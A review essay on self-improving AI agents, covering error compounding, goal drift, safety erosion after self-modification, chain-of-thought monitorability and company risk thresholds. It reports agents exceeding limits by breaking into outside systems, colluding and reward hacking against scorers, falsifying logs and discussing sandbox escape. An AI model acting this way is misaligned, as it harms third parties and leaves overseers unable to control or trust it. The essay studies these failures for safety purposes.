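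LIFE-HARNESS adds a remedy for each of the first three groups, such as blocking invalid commands and interrupting repetition. It raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy across four environments from 27.9% to 59.5%. The same scaffold improved GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 2.8 to 4.4 points on average. Strong models seem to avoid most of the tool-use mistakes that small models make. They can still gain a lot from a scaffold that addresses their own weaknesses, as Opus 5 did from Recuris.

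Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the question often has no general answer. *When Agents Fail (2026)* compared scaffolds on six benchmarks and found that their ranking depended on the model and the task. *Finding the Right Fit (2026)* examined ten pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task with different scaffolds. The models started nearly all the repairs themselves, but usually only after clear feedback from the scaffold that something was wrong.

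In one pair of runs, a command to an image editor froze. One scaffold stopped the command when it reached a time limit and reported the problem to the model, which recovered and finished the task in 11 minutes. The other scaffold kept waiting and reported nothing, so the model had no chance to recover and failed the task.

### When an error becomes part of the agent

An agent's mistake ordinarily affects only the current task, but an agent that can modify itself may carry the mistake into later ones. Suppose a bug-fixing agent wrongly concludes that a test is unreliable and ignores it. That mistake leaves one bug unfixed. But if the agent adds "ignore tests that fail only occasionally" to its own instructions, it can miss real bugs in later projects. If it also follows those instructions when modifying itself, the rule can distort its later changes too.

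Recuris shows how easily a system can make the wrong change. Its improver, which stays fixed, has to work out which part of the memory system caused a failure. To test whether a judge could do this, Yu and colleagues planted faults in three kinds of component. Given only the task's outcome, the judge named the right component 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A transcript raised this to 37%, and a detailed log of the memory system's state raised it to 65%, which would still leave about a third of repairs targeting the wrong part.

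The next safeguard is the test that each update must pass, but with only 10 to 14 tasks it was too noisy to detect small losses. Two runs of the same version could differ by up to 12 points. In one series of updates, the improvement on 86 separate tasks rose from 10.5 to 17.4 points, then fell to 9.3. Chance could explain much of that fall, but the test could not have shown whether it did. Old material also accumulates. Eight accepted updates added 51 skills, revised two and removed none.

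A simple model shows what a self-modifying agent needs. Let F be the average number of lasting faults in the agent, u the number of new ones that ordinary mistakes add per round, c the number that each existing fault causes per round, and r the share of faults that checks find and remove:

F<sub>t+1</sub> = F<sub>t</sub> + u + cF<sub>t</sub> − rF<sub>t</sub>

Suppose an agent makes u new faults per round on average, removes each existing fault with probability r per round, and each existing fault causes an average of c more per round. If r is greater than c, the average number of faults settles at u / (r − c). With one new fault every 20 rounds and a 10% chance of removing each fault per round, the agent has 0.5 faults on average if faults never cause others. If each fault causes 0.08 new ones per round, the average rises to 2.5. If each causes 0.10 or more, faults accumulate without limit.

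An agent is therefore reliable only if each lasting fault causes, on average, fewer than one further fault before something removes it. High accuracy on individual tasks lowers u but cannot make up for failing to meet this condition. To improve overall, the agent must also make useful changes that outweigh the harm from the remaining faults.

Recuris helps keep c low by never changing its improver or its acceptance test. Rewriting the improver can raise c, because a damaged improver makes worse changes, and rewriting the evaluator can lower r. A shift in the agent's goals can persist in the same way, and tests of ability may not reveal it.

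Removing faults also depends on measuring more than the agent's score. In another series of Recuris updates, the fourth version had a broken connection to its memory, so it didn't use its memory on any of the 86 tasks. The agent still ran normally, and its score fell almost to its starting level, which looked like diminishing returns. Yu and colleagues found the fault only because they had also counted how often the agent consulted its memory.

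## Do agents keep to their instructions over long runs and repeated self-modification?

An agent can complete its task while breaking its instructions. Suppose a company tells its bug-fixing agent to change files in one folder only, and the agent fixes the bug by editing a file in another folder. A test that checks only whether the bug is fixed will count this as a success. Better models and scaffolds make agents fail at their tasks less often, but they don't necessarily reduce forbidden shortcuts, because a more capable agent can find more of them.

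Long runs give an agent more occasions to break a rule. It meets more obstacles, some of which it could get around by doing something forbidden, and nobody is there to object. Even rare violations add up over many steps, and each one stays in the agent's history as an example it could follow.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in a simulated investment firm. An agent managed the firm's shares under standing instructions to pursue one goal, such as keeping the portfolio companies' carbon emissions low. The shares that served this goal did not serve a competing goal, such as profit. News articles then reported that rival funds were doing better, and investors complained by email. No message told the agent to change its goal, but once it began to drift, further articles praised the new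 direction.

The main score compares runs with and without this pressure:

drift = share of budget spent on the goal without pressure − share spent on it under pressure

An agent that spends 80% of its budget on the right shares when left alone and 60% under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The four models, all from 2024, scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when their goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. A firmer prompt that described the assigned goal as the agent's only goal removed most of the drift.

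The firmer prompt was not enough to prevent drift in another test, where the agent had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to low emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 steps, and its only lapse was keeping a few shares it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by altering the history given to the models. Meaningless filler of the same length caused much less drift, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. Replacing the agent's earlier replies with nonsense caused drift, which suggests that models copy the pattern of their own past behavior. Most of the correlations used to support this explanation were not statistically significant.

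Those scores are out of date. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test on models from 2025, and all of them kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The same models then took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, however, most models recovered. A self-improving system regularly hands an older version's logs and notes to a newer one, so the newer version could pick up habits it would not have developed by itself.

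An instruction can also conflict with what a model learned in training. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, told coding agents to skip a security check for speed, then put comments in the code that argued for the check. By the ninth of 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run. It rarely drifted from security towards speed. An owner might welcome this disobedience, but anyone who can write comments in the code could exploit it. Another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting users' privacy.

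The clearest results for models released in 2026 show agents breaking rules that are no longer in their context. When the scaffold summarises a long history, the summary may leave out a standing rule such as "never email anyone outside the company". Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After the history was summarised, the models broke a rule in 30% of cases. When the summary kept the rule, there were no violations.

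The agents broke the rules because summarization had dropped them from the context, not because their aims had changed. Models that never received the rules broke them in 47% of cases, since most of the rules were company policies that a model could not guess. Models mostly kept to prohibitions learned in training, such as not disclosing personal data. Reinserting the rules after each summary took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero.

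Agents don't always behave worse as a run goes on. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated a year of trading between agents and found that the odds of a misaligned message fell by about a tenth every 30 simulated days. The researchers had expected the odds to rise and could not determine why they fell. The choice of model can matter more than the length of the run. In one of the simulated societies in *Emergence World* (2026), two agents running on Gemini committed 216 of the 237 explicit violations. Agents running on Claude broke a rule in 0.04% of their actions there, though they had committed no violations in a society with only Claude agents.

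### When agents change themselves

Self-modification can make a change in conduct outlast the run, as it can with ordinary mistakes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after they had changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow, and found problems with all four. For weights, *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) gives more detailed figures, which appear in the first row here:

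| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Harmful requests refused | 96–99% | about 70–75% |
| Memory | Requests for harmful code refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | Requests for harmful code refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Tools | Cases handled unsafely | – | 65.5% |

**Weights.** Some models train on problems they set themselves. The training data in Shao and colleagues' experiments contained nothing explicitly harmful, yet every model they tested became less safe. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, the safety scores of models from three families fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 training steps and levelled off by step 500. In Shao and colleagues' test, a short round of safety training afterwards repaired little of the damage, raising one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%.

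A coding agent kept notes on strategies it had distilled from three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing. With the notes in view, it refused far fewer harmful requests, even though its weights had not changed. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) suggests that this happens because stored experience mostly describes how to get things done, which pushes an agent to act even where it should hold back. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9%. Memory can also change an agent's behavior suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety had collapsed.

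**Tools.** An agent may write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it on a job where it does harm. One agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, where a patient's age and postcode can be enough to identify them. The 65.5% in the table is an average over eight models, and the study has no earlier figure to compare it with.

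A system that tuned its own workflow to raise its coding scores ended up writing three answers to each request and combining them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, the most detailed answer tended to be the most harmful.

Most of these tests measure whether an agent refuses harmful requests. The results show that this safeguard can weaken while the agent improves at something else, and that a self-improvement loop that measures only coding scores wouldn't detect the change. They don't show that self-modifying agents acquire aims of their own, because an agent that refuses less often has become more obedient to whoever is asking.

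More recent agents have the same weakness. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving useful procedures as reusable skills. In one example, a user asks for a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and the agent saves the script as the standard way to set up a project. Later, someone with an innocent request gets the same script. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and in 15 the harm carried over into a new session. The conditions were harsh, since nine of the 21 tasks in each series were malicious requests. Every agent also ran on the same model. Checking skills both when they were saved and when they were reused cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

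#### Why a known fault can stay in place

A system may keep using a faulty version even after the fault is found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a program that checked permissions before every protected action. Language models rewrote it to run more efficiently, for instance by reusing an earlier permission instead of checking again. The rewritten programs passed every test. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone higher up could withdraw a permission, which made the saved permissions unreliable.

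The experiment used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own code for choosing parents and updating the archive, and parts of a similar system. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because that program had scored highly under the old rules, even though the archive also contained a correct program. When the system retested its archive under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed, but three of those programs still acted unsafely on a separate set of tests.

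A fault can also persist when the rules stay the same. Some systems keep running the current version if no proposed replacement passes, even when the current version has failed too. In one comparison, this left an unsafe program in use 14 times. Going back to the original program, which was still correct, solved the problem every time. Even with these precautions, the final programs cost over 43% less to run than the original, excluding the cost of testing.

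### What agents did in 2026

All these experiments took place in settings that researchers had built. In 2026, agents also broke into real systems, mostly during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic published an assessment of four such cases in September. Each Claude model had to find a piece of text hidden on a target machine. The instructions said that this was a simulation with no internet access and did not say which systems were off limits, but an error in the set-up had left the internet open. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

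| Model | What it made of its surroundings | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulation | Published malicious software in a public library; 15 outside systems installed it |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet | Broke into unrelated organisations' systems; stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Downloaded users' data and deleted records |
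| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after it could not abandon its task |

In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. It later concluded that this belief was part of the problem. Mythos 5 wrote that a website's defences looked like the real internet, and that uploading to the real library would be wrong. One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged only 1% of it to be real.

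Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility, but did not significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from uploading the software by its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest thing it had read, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The reminder's effect weakened after a few turns of the model's own activity, much as in the goal drift experiments.

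Anthropic therefore judged the conduct misaligned because the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, work with other agents or pursue any goal beyond the task. One reason for caution about the models' honesty is that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that they were private, compared with 13% otherwise.

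The finding about working with other agents applies only to these four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. According to the law firm Steptoe, agents in separate runs of the institute's tests, most of them runs of Mythos 5, left instructions for later agents in a public code repository.

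#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the break-in that the company disclosed in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents which should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

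Many of these agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, a form of reward hacking, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to help the others, so wanting to complete an assigned task doesn't fully explain their conduct. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

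These agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, unlike the Claude models in Anthropic's four cases. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, and they did not mention people, but a false record also misleads anyone who relies on it.

OpenAI's agents had used a public website in a similar way. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that over six weeks, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names on a German wiki. They shared test answers and discussed how to get around their restrictions. Willison infers from the messages that the tasks had a time limit and the agents left answers to help each other finish. OpenAI called the incident misalignment, according to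 Fortune (2026).

Such incidents seem rare relative to the number of runs. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and found no further case as serious as its four. But companies run agents so often that rare events still happen regularly. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Do small faults grow when models build their successors?

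None of these incidents involved an agent that had rewritten itself, but two details suggest how training might pass behavior from one model to the next without anyone choosing to teach it. Willison says training may have taught later agents where to find the wiki, though OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. Steptoe describes a model that was trained while an early version of the Hugging Face attackers' message board existed and that later rebuilt the board.

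The argument that misalignment could compound starts with a small fault like the one Anthropic found. Suppose a model tends to interpret evidence in whatever way lets it finish its task, and its company lets it build the next model. It writes training examples that contain the same tendency. It also writes the tests, and may leave out a test for a fault it hasn't detected in itself. The successor inherits the fault, adds others and builds a third model. After several generations, the result might differ greatly from what people wanted, though no single step looked alarming.

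The counter-argument is that a capable, mostly well-aligned model would try to make its successor well aligned too, and would be good at it. It could read far more transcripts and write far more tests than people can. A small flaw in one area of its alignment would not necessarily stop it from finding flaws in other areas. Jeff Clune's hope that open-ended algorithms will make AI safer depends on something like this argument.

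The disagreement is about how much of a fault survives each generation. As with the lasting faults in a self-modifying agent, misalignment either settles at some level or grows without limit. If half of it survives each generation, it settles at twice what each generation adds, and if 90% survives, at ten times. Real misalignment isn't a single quantity, and the surviving share is unlikely to stay constant, because the model making the corrections is the one with the faults. A slightly misaligned model might correct most of its faults, while a badly misaligned one might not try. Both sides could therefore be right about different starting points. That is why it matters that, as Vincent Conitzer objects, people have to get the first such model right without its help.

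There is some evidence that faults compound. Models continued the drift of a weaker predecessor, and archives kept unsafe programs because of their old scores. An automated judge can also share a model's mistake, as when Mythos 5's reasoning led one of Anthropic's monitors to treat the model's surroundings as simulated. The self-training results are more mixed because refusal rates fell quickly and then levelled off, which is more consistent with a fault that stabilizes than with one that keeps growing.

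Other results show that correction is possible. In the permissions experiment, language models promptly repaired the unsafe programs when they kept editing the current version and current tests determined what ran. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain the improvement. But people directed that training, and they knew what to look for because the incidents had already happened. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe.

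Even the 30% is hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Tests of long runs are also scarce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) discusses keeping an agent's goal stable by dividing it into parts that are easier to align, or by having the agent regularly reassess its course. The literature it covers has no benchmark for whether either method works over hours or days.

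None of these studies had a model build its successor, so none measures how much misalignment passes from one generation to the next. Researchers could measure this directly by planting a small, known fault in one of two identical models. Each model would then train several generations of successors, and people would examine every generation with tests that neither line of models had written or seen. Using small models would make the experiment affordable, but they might be worse than the leading models at both correcting a fault and hiding one.

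## Can people oversee agents that run for days and change themselves?

People can correct a fault in an agent only after they notice it, and agents now produce work faster than people can read it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read the extra lines. If reading a line takes as long as it did in 2024, reviews that took an hour a day that year would now take eight hours.

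In one project in April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Even if checking a fix takes only a tenth as long as writing it, a person would need nearly five months to check them all.

Alan Chan of the research group GovAI and his colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Oversight, as they use the term, requires people to understand the work and have the power to change it. Automation can increase the need for oversight by producing more code and more decisions to check. It can also make oversight harder, because researchers who no longer write code lose the detailed knowledge that helps them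 spot errors. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. If agents do the routine work, researchers have more time for review, although a company may prefer them to spend it building the next model. Chan and colleagues found little data on which effect is larger, or on how often human reviewers miss AI errors.

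### When models review models

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before it joins the codebase. In a test on past changes, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain, because those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time. But Anthropic gives no rate of false alarms, which also take up people's time. Anthropic also presents the bugs as mistakes that its engineers had missed, so the test is better evidence that Claude can find faults in people's code than in its own.

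That difference matters because a second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a batch of code contains 100 serious bugs and the model that wrote it finds 70 of them in its own review. A second reviewer that also finds 70%, independently of the first, would catch 21 of the remaining 30 and leave nine. A copy of the first model might miss the same 30. During the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's own monitors made the same mistake as a model. A reviewer from another company may share fewer blind spots with the model that wrote the code, though models trained on similar text could still share some.

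People can check the reviewer by examining a random sample of the changes it approves. If they find no serious fault in 300, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all approved changes contain one. That is reassuring for ordinary bugs, but if agents make 20,000 changes a month, up to 200 serious faults could remain. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, people would have to examine about 30,000 changes without finding a serious fault. These figures hold only if people recognise a fault when they see it.

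### What overseers can still read

An agent's actions often have more than one explanation. If a bug-fixing agent edits a test, it may be repairing a broken test or changing the test so that a bad fix passes. Its visible reasoning, the text it writes while working through the problem, can show which it is doing. After the break-in at Hugging Face, investigators learned from the agents' writing that the agents had recognised the attack as out of bounds.

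Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's chain of thought was a useful but fragile source of information. They asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions would affect it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces a May 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), based on 25 expert interviews, on how oversight could degrade. AISI then tracked the relevant properties while testing new models before release. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

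Oversight depends partly on models needing to write out their reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. These times are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may suit silent reasoning better than other work does. Even if an agent reasons silently, a project lasting several days leaves code, commands and notes, so overseers could still see what the agent did, but they would have less evidence of why it did it.

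The same progress that makes models useful seems partly responsible for making their visible reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make visible reasoning less informative: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first ability improved with some changes to model architecture, and as models got better at predicting text in pretraining, the initial stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how well people can monitor a model, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down, but it still expects visible reasoning to become harder to monitor as models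 improve.

These findings suggest that a self-improvement loop could make its models harder to oversee without anyone choosing that result, because its evaluator rewards performance and does not measure how readable the reasoning is. An automated researcher that improves pretraining is trying to raise the quantity that OpenAI links to silent reasoning, as Recursive's system did on a small scale when it set its NanoChat record. A system that trains its successors on its own output also uses more model-written data, which can increase models' control over what their reasoning shows.

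A company could add that measurement and reject changes that make a model too opaque, though its model might then be weaker than a competitor's. The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise AI for greater capability. OpenAI has its own reason to accept a weaker model, because it treats monitorability as a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to train or use. AISI says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly, so it is unclear what could replace visible reasoning if it became uninformative.

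### Why approving one version does not approve the next

When people approve an agent, they approve a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools and memory. An agent that changes itself soon differs from the one they approved. Suppose it changes six times a day and a careful review takes two days. By the time the reviewers finish, the version they examined is twelve versions out of date. Either each version has to wait for its review, which slows self-improvement to the pace of human review, or people have to trust versions that nobody has examined. Freezing the model's weights does not avoid this, because a new tool can greatly extend what the same model can do.

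Reviewing only the differences between versions is faster than reviewing each version in full, but it can miss changes that are harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose an agent stops checking its permissions before every action and instead stores them until the end of the session. Sessions last an hour, so the risk is small. A month later, another change lets sessions run for a week, which also looks reasonable because the change doesn't involve permissions. The agent can now act for days on a permission that somebody has withdrawn. Fifty accepted changes form 1,225 pairs that could interact, and some faults appear only when three changes combine.

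Whole companies have the same problem at a slower pace. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. METR published its review of the report's section on automated research on 5 November, nearly four months after that date. The system card for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated four days later. Even an entirely correct review of the July models could leave open how safe the new one was.

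### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

A July 2026 proposal for governed self-improving agents combines several safeguards. Each agent has a written goal, a bounded range of tasks and a list of approved tools, and it passes any task outside its range to another agent. It may propose improvements to itself, but the system accepts them only if evidence supports them. Permissions are in a layer outside the agent. The system can choose whether to work alone or consult the user, but that choice never overrides the permissions.

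Applied to a bug-fixing agent that wants a new search tool, the design might work like this:

1. The agent builds the tool in a separate copy of itself, while the approved version keeps working.
2. The system tests the tool alone, then tests the whole agent on old and new bugs.
3. If the results are good enough, the layer outside the agent checks whether the tool needs any new access, such as to the internet.
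4. If it does, a person decides. Otherwise the new version takes over, and the system keeps the old one in case it has to return to it.

The proposal is a design and a plan for testing it, with no results from a working system. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, with varied success.

Separate copies protect the working agent from a bad change, but they do not necessarily stop an agent from reaching outside systems. In the 2026 incidents, agents reached real systems from environments that were supposed to contain them, in some cases because the environments were set up incorrectly. The containment therefore needs testing before each run.

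There is better evidence for regression tests, which check that a new version can still do what the old one could. Retesting old versions after a rule change worked well in the permissions experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, although a few unsafe programs still passed. There have to be enough tests to detect small losses, and Recuris had too few. The tests also have to cover conduct as well as ability.

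Limits on what an agent may edit are common, but few experiments have compared the same system with and without them. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some indirect evidence, because its agents cheated more often when they could see the scoring functions. A limit enforced by code outside the agent also still applies when a summary drops the written rules, as happened in Chen's experiment. But an agent cannot repair a protected part that is wrong, as with the AIDE² scoring script.

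Rollback also worked in the permissions experiment, where the original program was still correct and nothing else depended on the new one. But rollback cannot undo what an agent has already done. For example, restoring an earlier version of Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious software from the outside systems that had installed it.

Many proposals rely on human approval, but it has the weakest direct evidence. Most experiments on self-modifying agents involve no human review, so they do not measure how many bad changes a reviewer would catch. People do notice problems that tests miss, as software maintainers did when they reviewed repairs that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. But those maintainers knew their projects well and had time to read each change, and people reviewing an agent that changes itself quickly may have neither advantage.

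Requiring approval only where it matters would reduce the waiting. In the sixty-step cycle with a two-hour wait per approval, requiring it for three steps instead of all sixty would cut the total wait from 120 hours to six. The agent's own description of its changes is a poor basis for choosing those steps. It would be safer to choose them by what a change affects, so that any change to network access, permissions or tests needs a person's approval, however the agent explains it.

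### Thresholds for automated research

Companies set thresholds in their safety policies for when the whole company should add protection or stop, which none of these safeguards determines. Anthropic describes its own policy as a voluntary framework. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects "dramatically accelerated progress", which the policy defines as two years' worth of progress in one year.

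If models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability and now gain 20, the increase meets the threshold only under three conditions. The earlier rate must be at least as fast as the rate during the best extended period without much help from AI. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, so a company that had simply bought more computing power would not qualify. The trend must also look likely to produce still greater acceleration if it continues. Doubling each researcher's output would not automatically meet the threshold, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power for experiments.

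OpenAI's threshold, full automation of AI research, is higher than Anthropic's and so gives a later warning. One sign of it would be a fivefold speed-up since 2024, so that a model generation that took a year then now takes about ten weeks. OpenAI's response is also stricter, since its policy is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's policy, as Zinner describes it, is to move to an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development work and uses AI to search for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment.

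### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR reviewed Anthropic's case on automated research twice in 2026. Anthropic's February risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse answers, and had counted a missing reply as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR asked Anthropic to report indicators that would reveal acceleration earlier.

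By August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment. It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but its best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between models, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. In its second assessment of the subject, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but it could easily have led readers to assume a much smaller number.

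Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Prospectus for investors | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had in the past identified an acceleration only afterwards |
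| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because under the policy the company can meet the threshold if it expects a doubling, even if it has not yet observed one. People still dispute whether the doubling has already happened. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, thinks it has. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) bases this on a separate assessment by METR, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. She works at METR but took no part in that assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

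On the public evidence, a doubling of the pace is plausible but not established. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the analysis treats the benchmarks. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, though it may have done so in the following months.

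The exact date matters more for whether the threshold works as a warning than for the danger from any one model. Anthropic has admitted that it once identified an acceleration only after the fact, which suggests that a test based only on observed progress would come too late. Benchmark results reflect earlier research, so by the time they show a faster trend, the company may be well into building the next model. Counting expected progress as well is a sensible remedy, but it makes the decision depend on forecasts that outsiders cannot check.

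In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic also told investors it had no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models fully autonomously without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that the company was considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. Until it makes that change, the company has only stated its intent. Even a written rule would depend on the company's willingness to keep it, and Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between late April and early July 2026.

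### How much can outsiders check?

METR has had better access to Anthropic than most outsiders. For the assessment that Cotra relies on, a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that its findings depended on evidence readers can't see.

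Earlier reviews had lost much less to redaction. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies withheld almost nothing important to the conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review and did neither. The difference is probably due to the subject. Evidence about what speeds up AI research also shows how to speed it up, so companies have a stronger commercial reason to keep it secret as they get closer to recursive self-improvement. The material hidden in November included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic then based its decision that it had met the threshold.

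Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the investigation despite the redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report.

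### A pause or a speed limit

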